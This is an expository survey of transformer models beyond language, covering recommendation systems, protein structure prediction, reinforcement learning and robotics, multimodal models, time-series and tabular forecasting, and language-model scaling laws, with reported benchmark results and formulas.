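For about a decade, large platforms built their recommendation systems differently. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the older design, which Meta had also used. It represents each pairing of a person and an item with thousands of features. Some are categories, such as the item's creator or the person's language, and each category has an embedding in an enormous table. Others are numbers that engineers define by hand, such as how often the person has clicked on posts about a topic. Several specialised networks then combine the features. Much of the work goes into feature crosses, which represent combinations of features. For example, living in Norway and looking at a ski jacket may together predict a purchase better than either fact does alone.

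Platforms also split recommendation into stages. *TGR* (2026), a report from Tencent, describes the usual order as retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and reranking, with separately trained models for the main stages. Retrieval narrows the catalogue to a shortlist, and the later stages score it more carefully.

The older design does well with modest compute but stops improving as it grows. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, its quality levelled off at about 200 billion parameters.

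### SASRec

Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, adapted the transformer decoder to this task a year after its publication. Their model, SASRec, keeps a person's most recent actions, up to 200 for film ratings and 50 for the other datasets. It adds a learned position vector to each item's embedding and passes the results through two blocks of masked attention and feed-forward layers. The output at position t is a vector Fₜ, which SASRec compares with the embedding Mᵢ of every item:

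r(i, t) = Fₜ · Mᵢ

SASRec recommends the items with the highest scores. It has no user embeddings, so two people with the same history get the same recommendations.

During training, SASRec predicts the next item at every position at once. At each position, training raises the score of the item the person chose next and lowers the score of one random item that they never chose:

loss = −log σ(r of the chosen item) − log(1 − σ(r of the random item))

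where σ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1.

To test the model, Kang and McAuley held back each person's last action, mixed that item with 100 random ones, and checked how often the model ranked it in the top ten:

| Dataset | Average actions per person | SASRec | Best rival | Ranking by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 7.6 | 48.5% | 46.1%, uses only the last item | 40.0% |
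| Amazon games | 9.3 | 74.1% | 68.4%, uses only the last item | 47.2% |
| Steam video games | 11.0 | 87.3% | 80.2%, recurrent | 71.7% |
| MovieLens films | 163.5 | 82.5% | 78.9%, convolutional | 43.3% |

SASRec beat both the simple models that had been best for short histories and the neural networks that had been best for long ones. It gave most weight to recent items when histories were short and also used older ones when they were long.

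Some parts of the transformer mattered less here than in translation. Removing the position vectors slightly improved the results on beauty products and slightly worsened them on films. Two attention heads did a little worse than one, perhaps because the vectors had only 50 numbers. Residual connections still mattered, especially on the sparsest data, probably because they carry the last item's embedding directly to the output.

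SASRec was also much faster to train. On one GPU, a pass through the film data took 1.7 seconds, compared with 19.1 for Caser, a convolutional network, and 30.7 for GRU4Rec+, a recurrent one. Kang and McAuley ran the other two models using their creators' code, so the 11-fold and 18-fold gaps reflect differences in software as well as model design.

### BERT4Rec and the problem of fair tests

BERT4Rec followed in 2019. Like BERT, it learns by predicting hidden items from the items on both sides. To make a recommendation, it adds a hidden item to the end of the sequence and predicts it. BERT4Rec reported better results than SASRec, which seemed to show that reading in both directions helped.

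*Revisiting Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation Beyond the LLM Paradigm* (Huang, 2025) reports that replication studies attribute much of BERT4Rec's advantage over SASRec to its training objective rather than to reading in both directions. BERT4Rec's loss compares the right item with the whole catalogue, whereas SASRec's original loss compares it with one random item. The original comparison of the two models therefore changed both the direction of reading and the difficulty of the training task.

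Huang also lists problems with the tests. Ranking an item against a small random sample can put models in a different order from ranking it against the full catalogue. In Kang and McAuley's results, recommending whatever was most popular already succeeded 72% of the time on Steam. Holding back each person's last action also lets a model train on other people's actions that happened after the one it has to predict. Small differences between models on these public datasets are therefore weak evidence that one design is better.

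### HSTU: actions as tokens

Zhai and colleagues rebuilt Meta's system around a transformer-like network called HSTU. They dropped the handmade numerical features and put what the person did into the sequence, alternating items with actions. If someone liked video A and skipped video B, and the system is considering video C, the sequence is

A, like, B, skip, C

and the output at C gives the probability of each action the person might take. The candidate can attend to the whole history in every layer. In SASRec, it meets the history only in the final dot product.

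A version that included only the items was worse than the older system at predicting consumption, such as whether a person would finish a video. The complete version, which also included people's actions, was clearly better than the older system.

HSTU also removes the softmax from attention. Zhai and colleagues argue that weights that always add up to 1 hide how many past actions match the candidate, a number that indicates how strong the user's interest is. HSTU replaces the separate feed-forward layer with a gate, computed from the input, that multiplies the output of attention number by number.

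These changes improved accuracy only a little. Researchers measure accuracy by normalised entropy, which is the model's loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average rate, so lower is better. In a small-scale test on Meta's data, HSTU scored 0.4937 on engagement, such as likes, and a transformer with the refinements common in language models scored 0.4945. On consumption, HSTU scored 0.7805 and the transformer 0.7822. Zhai and colleagues regard a difference of 0.001 as significant. HSTU's gains in efficiency were larger, as it ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast and used half the memory. Training a standard transformer for ranking failed altogether.

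Scoring thousands of candidates would still be too slow if each one required its own pass over the history. HSTU scores many candidates in one pass by adding them all to the sequence and using a mask to stop them from attending to one another. With a history of 1,000 tokens and 100 candidates, separate passes need about 100 million comparisons per head (100 × 1,000²), while a joint pass needs about 1.2 million (1,100²). This let Meta run a ranking model with 285 times the compute of the older one while processing more requests per second.

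Meta then ran A/B tests, which give a new system to a random share of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. In ranking, HSTU raised the main engagement measure by 12.4% and the main consumption measure by 4.4%. The older system was hard to beat because hundreds of people had improved it over several years. *MTGR* (2025) describes a similar change at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. An HSTU-based model, trained on six months of data, beat a system that had been learning continuously for two years by 1.90% and 1.02% on two online measures, and cost 12% less to run.

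Quality also kept improving with compute, which had not happened with the older design. For ranking, Zhai and colleagues fitted

normalised entropy = 0.549 − 0.0053 × ln C

where C is the training compute per day in petaFLOPs (10¹⁵ operations). Ten times more compute lowers normalised entropy by about 0.012, twelve times the change they consider significant. The trend held over a thousandfold range of compute, and the largest run came close to the total training compute of GPT-3. At the low end, the older design could still win because of its handmade features.

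The largest model had 1.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3. The comparison is misleading because, as Huang points out, the recommendation model keeps nearly all its parameters in the embedding tables, which store items, and few in the attention layers.

### Generating items from short codes

All these systems give each candidate a score. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, contrast this with generating the recommended item directly. A language model can generate text directly because it picks each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, but a catalogue can have billions of items. Generative retrieval therefore gives each item a short sequence of codes, called a semantic ID, and trains a transformer to generate the codes one at a time.

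The codes come from the item's content. A separate network turns its text or images into a vector, and the nearest entry in a small codebook gives the first code. Software subtracts that entry from the vector, finds the nearest entry to the remainder in a second codebook, and repeats this a few times. With 256 entries per codebook, three codes can distinguish about 17 million items and four codes about 4.3 billion, yet the transformer chooses among only 256 options at each step. Similar items tend to share their first codes, so a new video about baking usually starts with codes the model has already been trained on.

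TIGER, published by Google researchers in 2023, introduced this approach to retrieval. OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, replaces both retrieval and ranking with one generator, which has 0.1 to 8 billion parameters depending on the version. A single model could avoid the errors that occur when an early stage discards an item that a later stage would have ranked highly.

When a model recommends an item by generating its codes, a wrong first code leads to the wrong part of the catalogue, and later codes can't correct it. Generating a whole list this way is also slow, and each stage of Tencent's system has only tens of milliseconds. *TGR* describes two models that address these problems. BARGE draws on more of the context around each item and re-evaluates whole code sequences, and it beat OneRec by 10–17% in Tencent's offline tests. HiGR plans the whole list before filling in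 the items, and nearly always finishes within 50 milliseconds.

In live use, BARGE raised the click-through rate by 0.60% and reading time by 1.70%, which shows that generative retrieval is practical. However, Tencent still combines it with scoring. The company deployed BARGE as one of several sources of candidates within its existing cascade of stages, and it also runs a transformer that scores individual items in the ranking stage.

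### What scaling achieved in 2026

HSTU's results raised the question of where extra compute helps most. At Netflix, Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, trained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting the embedding and output layers. Each training cycle used 2 trillion behaviour tokens, nearly seven times as many tokens as GPT-3's training. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the title a person chose is first in the list, 0.5 if it is second, and so on. For each type of task, they fitted

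P(N) = P₀ − (N/N₀)^(−a)

where N is the number of parameters, P₀ is the score that the curve approaches but never reaches, and N₀ and a set how fast it gets there.

| Type of task | Fitted ceiling P₀ | Gain of the 1-billion model over the 2-million model | Loss when predictions are 48 hours old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term taste | 0.311 | 22.5% | at most 4% |
| Short-term engagement | 0.604 | 11.3% | 41% |
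| Choices driven by timing or availability | 1.075 | 7.4% | 18% |

Predictions of short-term engagement were already close to their estimated ceiling, so a larger model alone would add little. Predictions of long-term taste scored lowest and had more room to improve. The ceilings are rough estimates, since a mean reciprocal rank can't exceed 1. The formula behind them fitted the data better than the straight line on a logarithmic scale that Meta used, but it also has one more adjustable number, which makes a better fit easier to get.

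The larger model in the table also had a different training objective, a different output layer and better handling of new titles, so the gains don't come from size alone. Netflix measured the gains in a week-long test on 1 million users, without changing what those users were shown. Xu and colleagues also mention positive A/B tests but give no figures.

The last column shows a problem that language models don't have. Platforms often compute recommendations in advance to save time, so a person may have already watched the predicted title by the time they open the app. Netflix therefore trained its model to predict a set of future choices, halving the weight for each additional hour into the future. This raised scores for 48-hour-old predictions by 22–28%, but lowered scores for fresh predictions on two of the three types of task.

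Two reports from Meta examine longer histories. In *LLaTTE*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much normalised entropy fell in advertising for every tenfold increase in the compute used to process a person's history. They consider a 0.02% reduction enough to affect revenue.

| Where the compute goes | Model that knows which ad it is scoring | Model that knows only the person |
|---|---|---|
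| Longer histories | 0.238% | 0.094% |
| More layers | 0.106% | 0.092% |
| Longer vectors | 0.091% | 0.102% |

Longer histories helped most, but only when the model could search them for events relevant to a particular ad. Adding layers helped more when the tokens described the content. Going from one layer to four lowered normalised entropy by 0.07 points when tokens carried only item numbers, and by 0.118 points when they also carried a language model's vectors describing the content. Xiong and colleagues call such content a prerequisite for scaling, though in their results depth also helped somewhat without it.

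Ding, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, made HSTU cheaper to run on long histories. They dropped the alternation of items and actions and added each action's embedding to its item's, which halves the sequence. The candidate's own action stays blank so that the model can't copy the answer. Each event attends only to its neighbours and to one block of history that all events share, so the cost grows in proportion to the length of the history. Later layers process only the most recent part. The table compares the two designs with the same input format:

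| Design | Events in the history | Layers | Change in normalised entropy | Compute to score one example (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSTU | 3,072 | 6 | baseline | 0.118 |
| HSTU | 16,384 | 10 | −0.44% | 4.692 |
| New design | 3,072 | 14 | −0.00% | 0.070 |
| New design | 16,384 | 18 | −0.78% | 0.436 |

The new design used about a tenth of the compute and gained nearly twice as much from long histories. In 30-day A/B tests, it raised consumption by 4.1% and engagement measures by 2.3–8.2% compared with HSTU.

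More layers don't always help much, however. *TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang et al., 2026) describes a LinkedIn model that separates the network that processes a person's history from the one that compares candidates with it. Deepening the history network helped much less beyond about four layers. With more user feedback to train on, extra compute became more useful in the comparison network. This doesn't contradict Meta's 18-layer model, because LinkedIn kept the size of the comparison network fixed, while Meta lengthened the history as it added layers.

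### Scaling within tens of milliseconds

LinkedIn's system handles about 20,000 requests a second with roughly 500 to 1,200 candidates each, so it scores at least 10 million candidates a second. TransX meets this load by processing a person's history only when it changes. It stores the resulting keys and values, so each request only has to compare them with the candidates. According to Xu and colleagues at LinkedIn, this allowed about five times as much compute per request as an HSTU-style system at the same serving cost. In A/B tests, TransX raised the click-through rate by 6.0% and conversions, such as sign-ups or purchases, by 4.5%.

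Meta's advertising system splits the work too. A large model runs in the background whenever a person does something valuable, such as buying a product, and summarises their history in 2,048 numbers. A much smaller model reads this summary when an ad is needed. About half of the large model's improvement carried over to the small one. Together, they raised conversions on Facebook's Feed and Reels by 4.3% without measurably increasing delay.

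### How recommendation differs from language

A language model's vocabulary is fixed before training, but a platform's catalogue changes every minute, and a new film has no viewing history from which to learn an embedding. So Netflix gives each title two vectors, one learned from viewing histories and one based on its description, human-written labels and links to other titles. In training, the model sometimes has to work without the first, which prepares it for new titles. In the Netflix test, the score for new titles rose by 28.1%, the largest gain in the test, though the models compared also differed in size.

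Learned item embeddings also don't transfer between companies. Item 48,213 may be a film on one service and a pair of shoes on another, whereas the word "river" means much the same thing in any English text. So no one can pretrain a model on every company's item IDs the way OpenAI pretrained GPT on web text. Content vectors and semantic IDs could help, because similar descriptions get similar vectors whichever company they come from.

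Recommendation data also differs in structure from text. People can choose only from what an earlier system showed them, so the training data reflects that system's selections as well as their tastes. Huang also found that the most common 1% of tokens accounted for about 52% of a sample of Wikipedia, while the most-rated 1% of films accounted for about 9% of MovieLens ratings. He suggests that such differences may explain why recommendation has been harder to scale, but offers the comparison as motivation, not evidence, because films and word pieces are such different units.

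Companies produced nearly all the evidence on scaling, using private data that outsiders can't check. Their A/B tests are the most convincing evidence because they measure what real people did, but each compares a new system with the company's previous one. Ding and colleagues compared their design with five others, all of which use some form of attention, so the results can't show how a modern recurrent network would do.

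Ding and colleagues also ran one test on public data, the KuaiRand short-video histories, with only 256 events per person. Meta's own optimised transformer, which has extra normalisation to keep training stable, had a normalised entropy of 0.8688 (lower is better), and DIN, a 2018 model that weights past items by their relevance to the candidate, had 0.8685. HSTU had 0.8676 and the new design 0.8626. On Meta's private data, with 3,072 events per person, DIN was clearly worse than the optimised transformer. The transformer's advantage in recommendation may therefore depend on long histories and a great deal of data, which few researchers outside these companies have.

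## Where else does it work, and where has it done badly?

Transformers had long sequences and trillions of examples to learn from in recommendation, but far fewer examples in protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are linked, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. By 2021 laboratories had determined the shapes of only about 100,000 distinct proteins, and determining a single one could take months or years.

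### Rows, columns and pairs in AlphaFold 2

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the DeepMind system that came first in CASP14, a blind test on newly solved protein structures. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), while the next best system's was 2.8.

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins and lines them up in a table, with one row per protein and one column per residue. If two residues touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, so residues whose columns change together may be in contact. The network also keeps a second table with a vector for every pair of residues.

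Attention over the whole alignment would be enormous. With 128 proteins of 256 residues, each head would need about 1.07 billion weights. AlphaFold 2 attends along rows and then along columns, which takes about 12.6 million. In a row, residues of the same protein attend to one another, and the pair table influences the weights:

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ + bᵢⱼ)

The new term, bᵢⱼ, is a number computed from the pair vector for residues i and j. If the pair table suggests that two residues are close, b can raise the weight between them. *Toward the appropriate interpretation of Alphafold2* notes that ordinary self-attention has no such term, and that AlphaFold 2 also adds a gate that filters the values. Within a column, attention links residues at the same position in proteins from different species. The alignment then updates the pair table.

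The pair table has its own update rule, based on geometry. If residue 5 is within 8 ångströms of residue 40, and residue 40 is within 8 of residue 90, then residues 5 and 90 can be at most 16 apart. The network therefore updates the vector for each pair using the vectors for the other two sides of every triangle that contains it. One version of this update uses attention, and another only multiplies and adds. Networks with either version alone were accurate, and networks with both were the most accurate.

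After 48 of these blocks, a final module treats each residue as a small rigid body and moves all of them into place. Its attention compares points in space and gives the same result however the protein is rotated. AlphaFold 2 thus kept attention, feed-forward layers and residual connections, but added many design features based on biology and geometry. Jumper and colleagues credit these features for the network's ability to learn from so few examples. AlphaFold 2 also depends on the alignment, and its accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

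### Removing the biology

DeepMind later removed some of this. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended the system to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, for which rules about amino acids don't work. AlphaFold 3 processes the alignment in only four simple blocks, but its 48 main blocks keep the pair table and its triangle updates. A diffusion model, similar in principle to those that generate images, then produces the atom positions, with no built-in treatment of rotation. The team had found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's final module reduced accuracy only modestly.

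The change introduced a problem, because diffusion models can invent plausible structure where a real protein is loose and disordered. The team therefore trained the model partly on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which show such regions as long open loops.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, went further. Their model, from Apple, uses only standard transformer blocks, with no alignments, pair table or triangle updates. It learns about rotation from randomly turned copies of each protein. The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, with 1 as a perfect match:

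| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold, which uses no alignments | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |

A plain transformer comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier protein-structure test and improves with size, but it is well behind on the harder one. It also relies on more biological knowledge than its design suggests. It takes its input from a separate language model pretrained on protein sequences, and most of its roughly 9 million training structures are predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. As with DeiT, which learned from a convolutional teacher, part of the knowledge comes from the training data instead of the architecture.

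### Actions as tokens

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. The usual methods estimate how much future reward each situation or action is worth. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, instead treated recorded behaviour as text to continue. Each time step becomes three tokens: the total reward still to come, the current state, and the action taken. If the rewards in a short recording were 0, 2 and 1, the sequence is

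3, s₁, a₁, 3, s₂, a₂, 1, s₃, a₃

where s is a state and a an action. A masked transformer learns to predict each action from everything before it. To use the model, a person sets the first number to the reward they want, and software subtracts each reward as it arrives. The model matched or beat the leading methods that learn from recordings without modelling the environment, on Atari games, simulated robots and a memory task. The related Trajectory Transformer, as *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) describes it, cuts every number in the sequence into discrete tokens and searches for a good continuation.

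Decision Transformer uses standard transformer blocks and builds in almost no knowledge of control, which leaves a weakness. Suppose one recording reaches a junction quickly and then gets lost, while another reaches it slowly and then finds the goal. The best plan joins the quick first half to the successful second half. A method that estimates values can learn that the junction is a good place to be, but Decision Transformer has no example of the quick first half followed by a high reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this problem of stitching trajectories together the approach's central limitation.

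The next generation of robot models started from pretrained language models that also accept images. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, divides each component of an arm's movement into 256 steps and writes the movement as tokens, so the same output layer produces words and movements. On objects and settings absent from the robot data, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1, which lacked that pretraining. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, learned from about 970,000 robot demonstrations in the same format.

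Transformer blocks and their pretraining carried over well to robots, but writing movements like words turned out to be a poor fit. A seven-number action takes seven tokens, generated one after another. In 2025 Moo Jin Kim, Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang changed OpenVLA to produce several actions at once, as continuous numbers. Average success on a set of simulated household tasks rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, and the model generated actions 26 times faster. That year the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in its training data, though they still made mistakes.

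### Text, images and sound in one network

One transformer can process several kinds of input if their vectors have the same length. Usually, each kind has its own encoder. In LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, an image transformer turns a picture into 576 vectors, and a small feed-forward network converts them to the length the language model uses. These vectors are placed in the same sequence as the word embeddings, and ordinary self-attention links the two. Systems that pair a Conformer with a language model handle speech the same way.

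The other way to combine images and text is to give them a shared vocabulary. Meta's Chameleon, from 2024, represents a 512 × 512 image as 1,024 tokens drawn from 8,192 possible codes, and trains one transformer from the start on mixed text and images, so it can generate images as well as interpret them. The codes reproduce text-heavy images poorly, which limits the model on tasks such as reading documents. Training was also unstable at large sizes until the team normalised queries and keys before comparing them.

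Models that handle video with sound must also align the two in time. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, from 2025, uses a rotary encoding with separate parts for time, height and width, and places sound and pictures from the same two seconds next to each other. All these models use nearly standard main blocks, and domain knowledge enters through the encoders, the codes and the positions.

### Forecasting: a single layer against five transformers

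Time series are lists of measurements, such as hourly electricity use. By 2022 researchers had published a run of specialised transformers for predicting them far ahead. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five of them with a model that has only one layer:

x̂ = Wx

where x holds the last L values, x̂ the next T values, and W is a T × L table of parameters. Each predicted value is a fixed weighted sum of past ones. Two variants first separate out the trend or subtract the latest value. On nine datasets, including traffic, weather and influenza cases, the linear models mostly had 20–50% lower mean squared error than the best transformer. In the closest case, the gap was under 1%.

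Earlier papers had compared their transformers, which predicted all the steps at once, with methods that predict one step at a time and feed each prediction back in, so that errors accumulate. Zeng and colleagues suspected that much of the reported progress came from this difference, and their linear models also predict all the steps at once.

They also tested whether the transformers used the order of the data. Shuffling the past values of exchange rates raised the linear model's error by 27% and left the transformers' errors almost unchanged. On hourly readings from an electrical transformer station, where daily cycles are clear, shuffling raised the errors of two of the three transformers by 57% and 73%. In another test, they simplified one transformer, Informer, in stages. On the station data, its error fell from 0.865 to 0.613 when linear layers replaced attention, and to 0.400 when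 only one linear layer remained.

One choice favoured the linear models, which received 336 past values while the transformers received 96. Zeng and colleagues explained that the transformers tend to overfit longer inputs. Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, removed this objection by running three of the transformers with six input lengths and keeping the best result. They then proposed a better transformer, PatchTST, which makes a token from 16 consecutive values and processes each series separately. On road traffic, 96 hours ahead:

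| Model | Past hours | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| FEDformer, an earlier transformer | 336 | 0.597 |
| Linear model (DLinear) | 336 | 0.410 |
| Transformer on separate series, one hour per token | 96 | 0.518 |
| The same | 336 | 0.397 |
| PatchTST | 336 | 0.367 |
| PatchTST with pretraining on hidden patches | 336 | 0.349 |

PatchTST generally beat the linear model, especially on the larger datasets, so the 2022 result was evidence against the specialised designs more than against the transformer block. However, Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, converted forecasting transformers into plain feed-forward networks step by step and found that the transformer blocks often already behaved like feed-forward networks. They attribute this to the way the models embed numbers. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) argues that, on series where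 each value is a weighted sum of earlier ones plus noise, transformers face limits that classical linear forecasters don't.

### Pretrained forecasters

The strongest forecasting transformers can now forecast series they were not trained on. Google's TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026, has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points. According to *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), the model turns every 32 values into a token, alternates between attention along time and attention across related series, and produces the whole forecast in one pass. It ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) finds that the model's error on short forecasts is 30–49% lower than that from repeating the last season's values.

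Public benchmarks may overstate how well such models perform. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a count finding that only about 6% of 401 test datasets were absent from every model's training data. They therefore generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes and compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods such as ARIMA, which predicts from recent values and forecast errors.

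A pretrained transformer is now a safe default for short forecasts, though a well-chosen classical method can still be more accurate. For forecasts 12 steps ahead, the error of the pretrained transformer TimesFM-3 was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best method's in at least one case. Classical methods fell furthest behind when the data covered only two seasonal cycles. With four or more cycles of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. On forecasts 25 to 48 steps ahead, TimesFM-3 predicted a decline in a series that had levelled off. On 101 real economic series recorded after its training data ended, its accuracy was not significantly different from that of classical methods.

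### Tables of data

Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, long worked best on tables with a row per customer or patient. *TabArena* (2025) compared models by Elo rating, which turns head-to-head wins into one number, as in chess. Tuned and combined versions of RealMLP, a feed-forward network, scored 1569, and those of LightGBM, a tree method, scored 1532. TabPFN v2, a transformer, scored 1414. Its limit of 10,000 rows may have lowered its rating, and it was the best model on 11 datasets, while RealMLP was best on one.

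TabPFN uses in-context learning. Its input contains the training rows with their answers and the new rows without them, and it predicts the missing answers. Its makers, Prior Labs, train it on artificial tables. Rows have no natural order, so it helps that attention doesn't depend on order. Numbers need careful encoding, however. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the company's September report, describes giving each cell both its standardised value and its rank within the column. Taking the logarithm of incomes doesn't change their ranks, and one very large income doesn't push the other ranks close together.

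Transformers have since improved relative to conventional models on tabular data. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, accepts a million rows and ranks first on TabArena's 51 datasets. Its strongest version won 96% of comparisons with the best conventional model. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the benchmark's makers chose the 51 datasets from 1,053.

Those datasets use random splits, so test rows resemble training rows. *Beyond IID* (2026) collected 142 harder datasets, including some that test on hospitals or countries absent from training, or on later dates. In June 2026 the pretrained transformers matched or beat the alternatives up to 100,000 rows, but trees and conventional networks led on grouped and very large tables. Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which makes this unfavourable finding more credible. Three months later TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, according to its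 makers, though tuned feed-forward networks still led on grouped, time-ordered and large data.

### Data, noise and relations between tokens

Scarce data is the most common explanation for the failures. Zeng and colleagues tested it by cutting the traffic training data from about 17 months to one year. The error usually fell slightly, but the test is weak because both amounts are tiny. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary patch transformer that matched the leading pretrained forecasters. For a fixed number of training steps, combining real and artificial series worked much better than using either alone, and richer data helped more than a larger model. Variety seems to matter as well as volume. AlphaFold 2 had few known structures to train on, but one of the databases it searches holds 2.2 billion protein sequences.

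Noise explains some failures too. In 96-day forecasts of exchange rates, repeating the last value gave an error of 0.081, while the best transformer in Zeng and colleagues' comparison had an error of 0.148. A flexible model can fit chance movements that a simple one doesn't. Transformers can still be useful on noisy data, though. *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting* (2026) planted weak patterns in artificial data. Lasso, a linear method that discards weak inputs, did well on linear patterns, but only the transformer detected interactions between features.

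The third explanation is that a token may contain too little information. The word "river" helps determine which other words matter, but a single reading of 21 degrees gives attention little to match on. PatchTST's improvement from 0.397 to 0.367 suggests that grouping readings into patches fixes part of this. Relations between series also help when they are informative. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) found in *t0* that giving their forecaster known future facts, such as planned events, raised its skill score by 6.3 percentage points across 30 tasks. But PatchTST did better than earlier transformers while ignoring relations between series, so these relations can also add noise.

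Attention helps most when tokens carry enough information to determine which other tokens are relevant to them, and it needs either a lot of varied data or built-in structure to learn this. When the next value in a series is a fixed weighted sum of recent values, a linear model already has the right form. Attention may not be essential even in pretrained forecasting models. IBM Research reported that FlowState, a forecaster built on a state space model, led comparable models on a public benchmark for single-value forecasts at its release.

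## What happened to capabilities as transformers grew?

Varied data helped time-series models more than a larger network did. Both help language models, and the gains are regular enough that researchers write them as formulas, called scaling laws, and use small models to forecast the loss of much larger ones. Researchers have found it much harder to forecast what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

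### The power law

The basic formula, as *From Approximation to Emergence* gives it, has the form that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and transformers:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C can be the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or the compute, and L∞ is the loss that no model could remove. The formula summarises measurements and doesn't follow from a theorem, so the exponent α can change outside the range that researchers have tested.

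In a 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws of this kind without the floor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists their exponents as 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for training tokens. Multiplying the parameters by ten therefore lowers the loss by about 16% if there is enough text, and multiplying the text by ten lowers it by about 20% if the network is large enough. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. For a given number of parameters, the network's width and depth made very little difference within a wide range.

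Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a growing amount of compute between network size and training text. Larger networks learned more from each token, so they recommended training very large networks on relatively little text and stopping well before the loss levelled off. They estimated that parameters should grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute should go into 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. GPT-3, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter, fitted this advice.

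### The Chinchilla correction

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that such models had trained on far too little text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs they kept the model size fixed and varied the amount of text. In another they kept the compute fixed and varied the size. They also fitted a formula to all the results:

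L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the floor. The second term is the error from a network that is too small, and the third is the error from too little text. For a fixed budget, N can grow only if D shrinks by the same factor. The loss is lowest where a small shift of compute from one to the other changes nothing, which happens when

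αa/N^α = βb/D^β

If the two exponents are about equal, this balance holds only when the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D, grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues reached that rule from their measurements, concluding that the text should double whenever the parameters double.

GPT-3's budget makes a good worked example. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, C = 6ND. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their rule, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives C = 120N², and so

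N = √(C/120) = √(2.6 × 10²¹) ≈ 51 billion parameters

with about 1 trillion tokens. The table repeats the calculation for a budget 100 times larger, where the two rules differ much more.

| Compute | How the budget is divided | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 × 10²³ | GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| 3.15 × 10²³ | Chinchilla rule | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 20 |
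| 3.15 × 10²⁵ | Kaplan's exponents, starting from GPT-3 | 5 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 0.2 |
| 3.15 × 10²⁵ | Chinchilla rule | 512 billion | 10.2 trillion | 20 |

The test clearly favoured the new rule. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025). Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also needed less compute to run, because it had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher.

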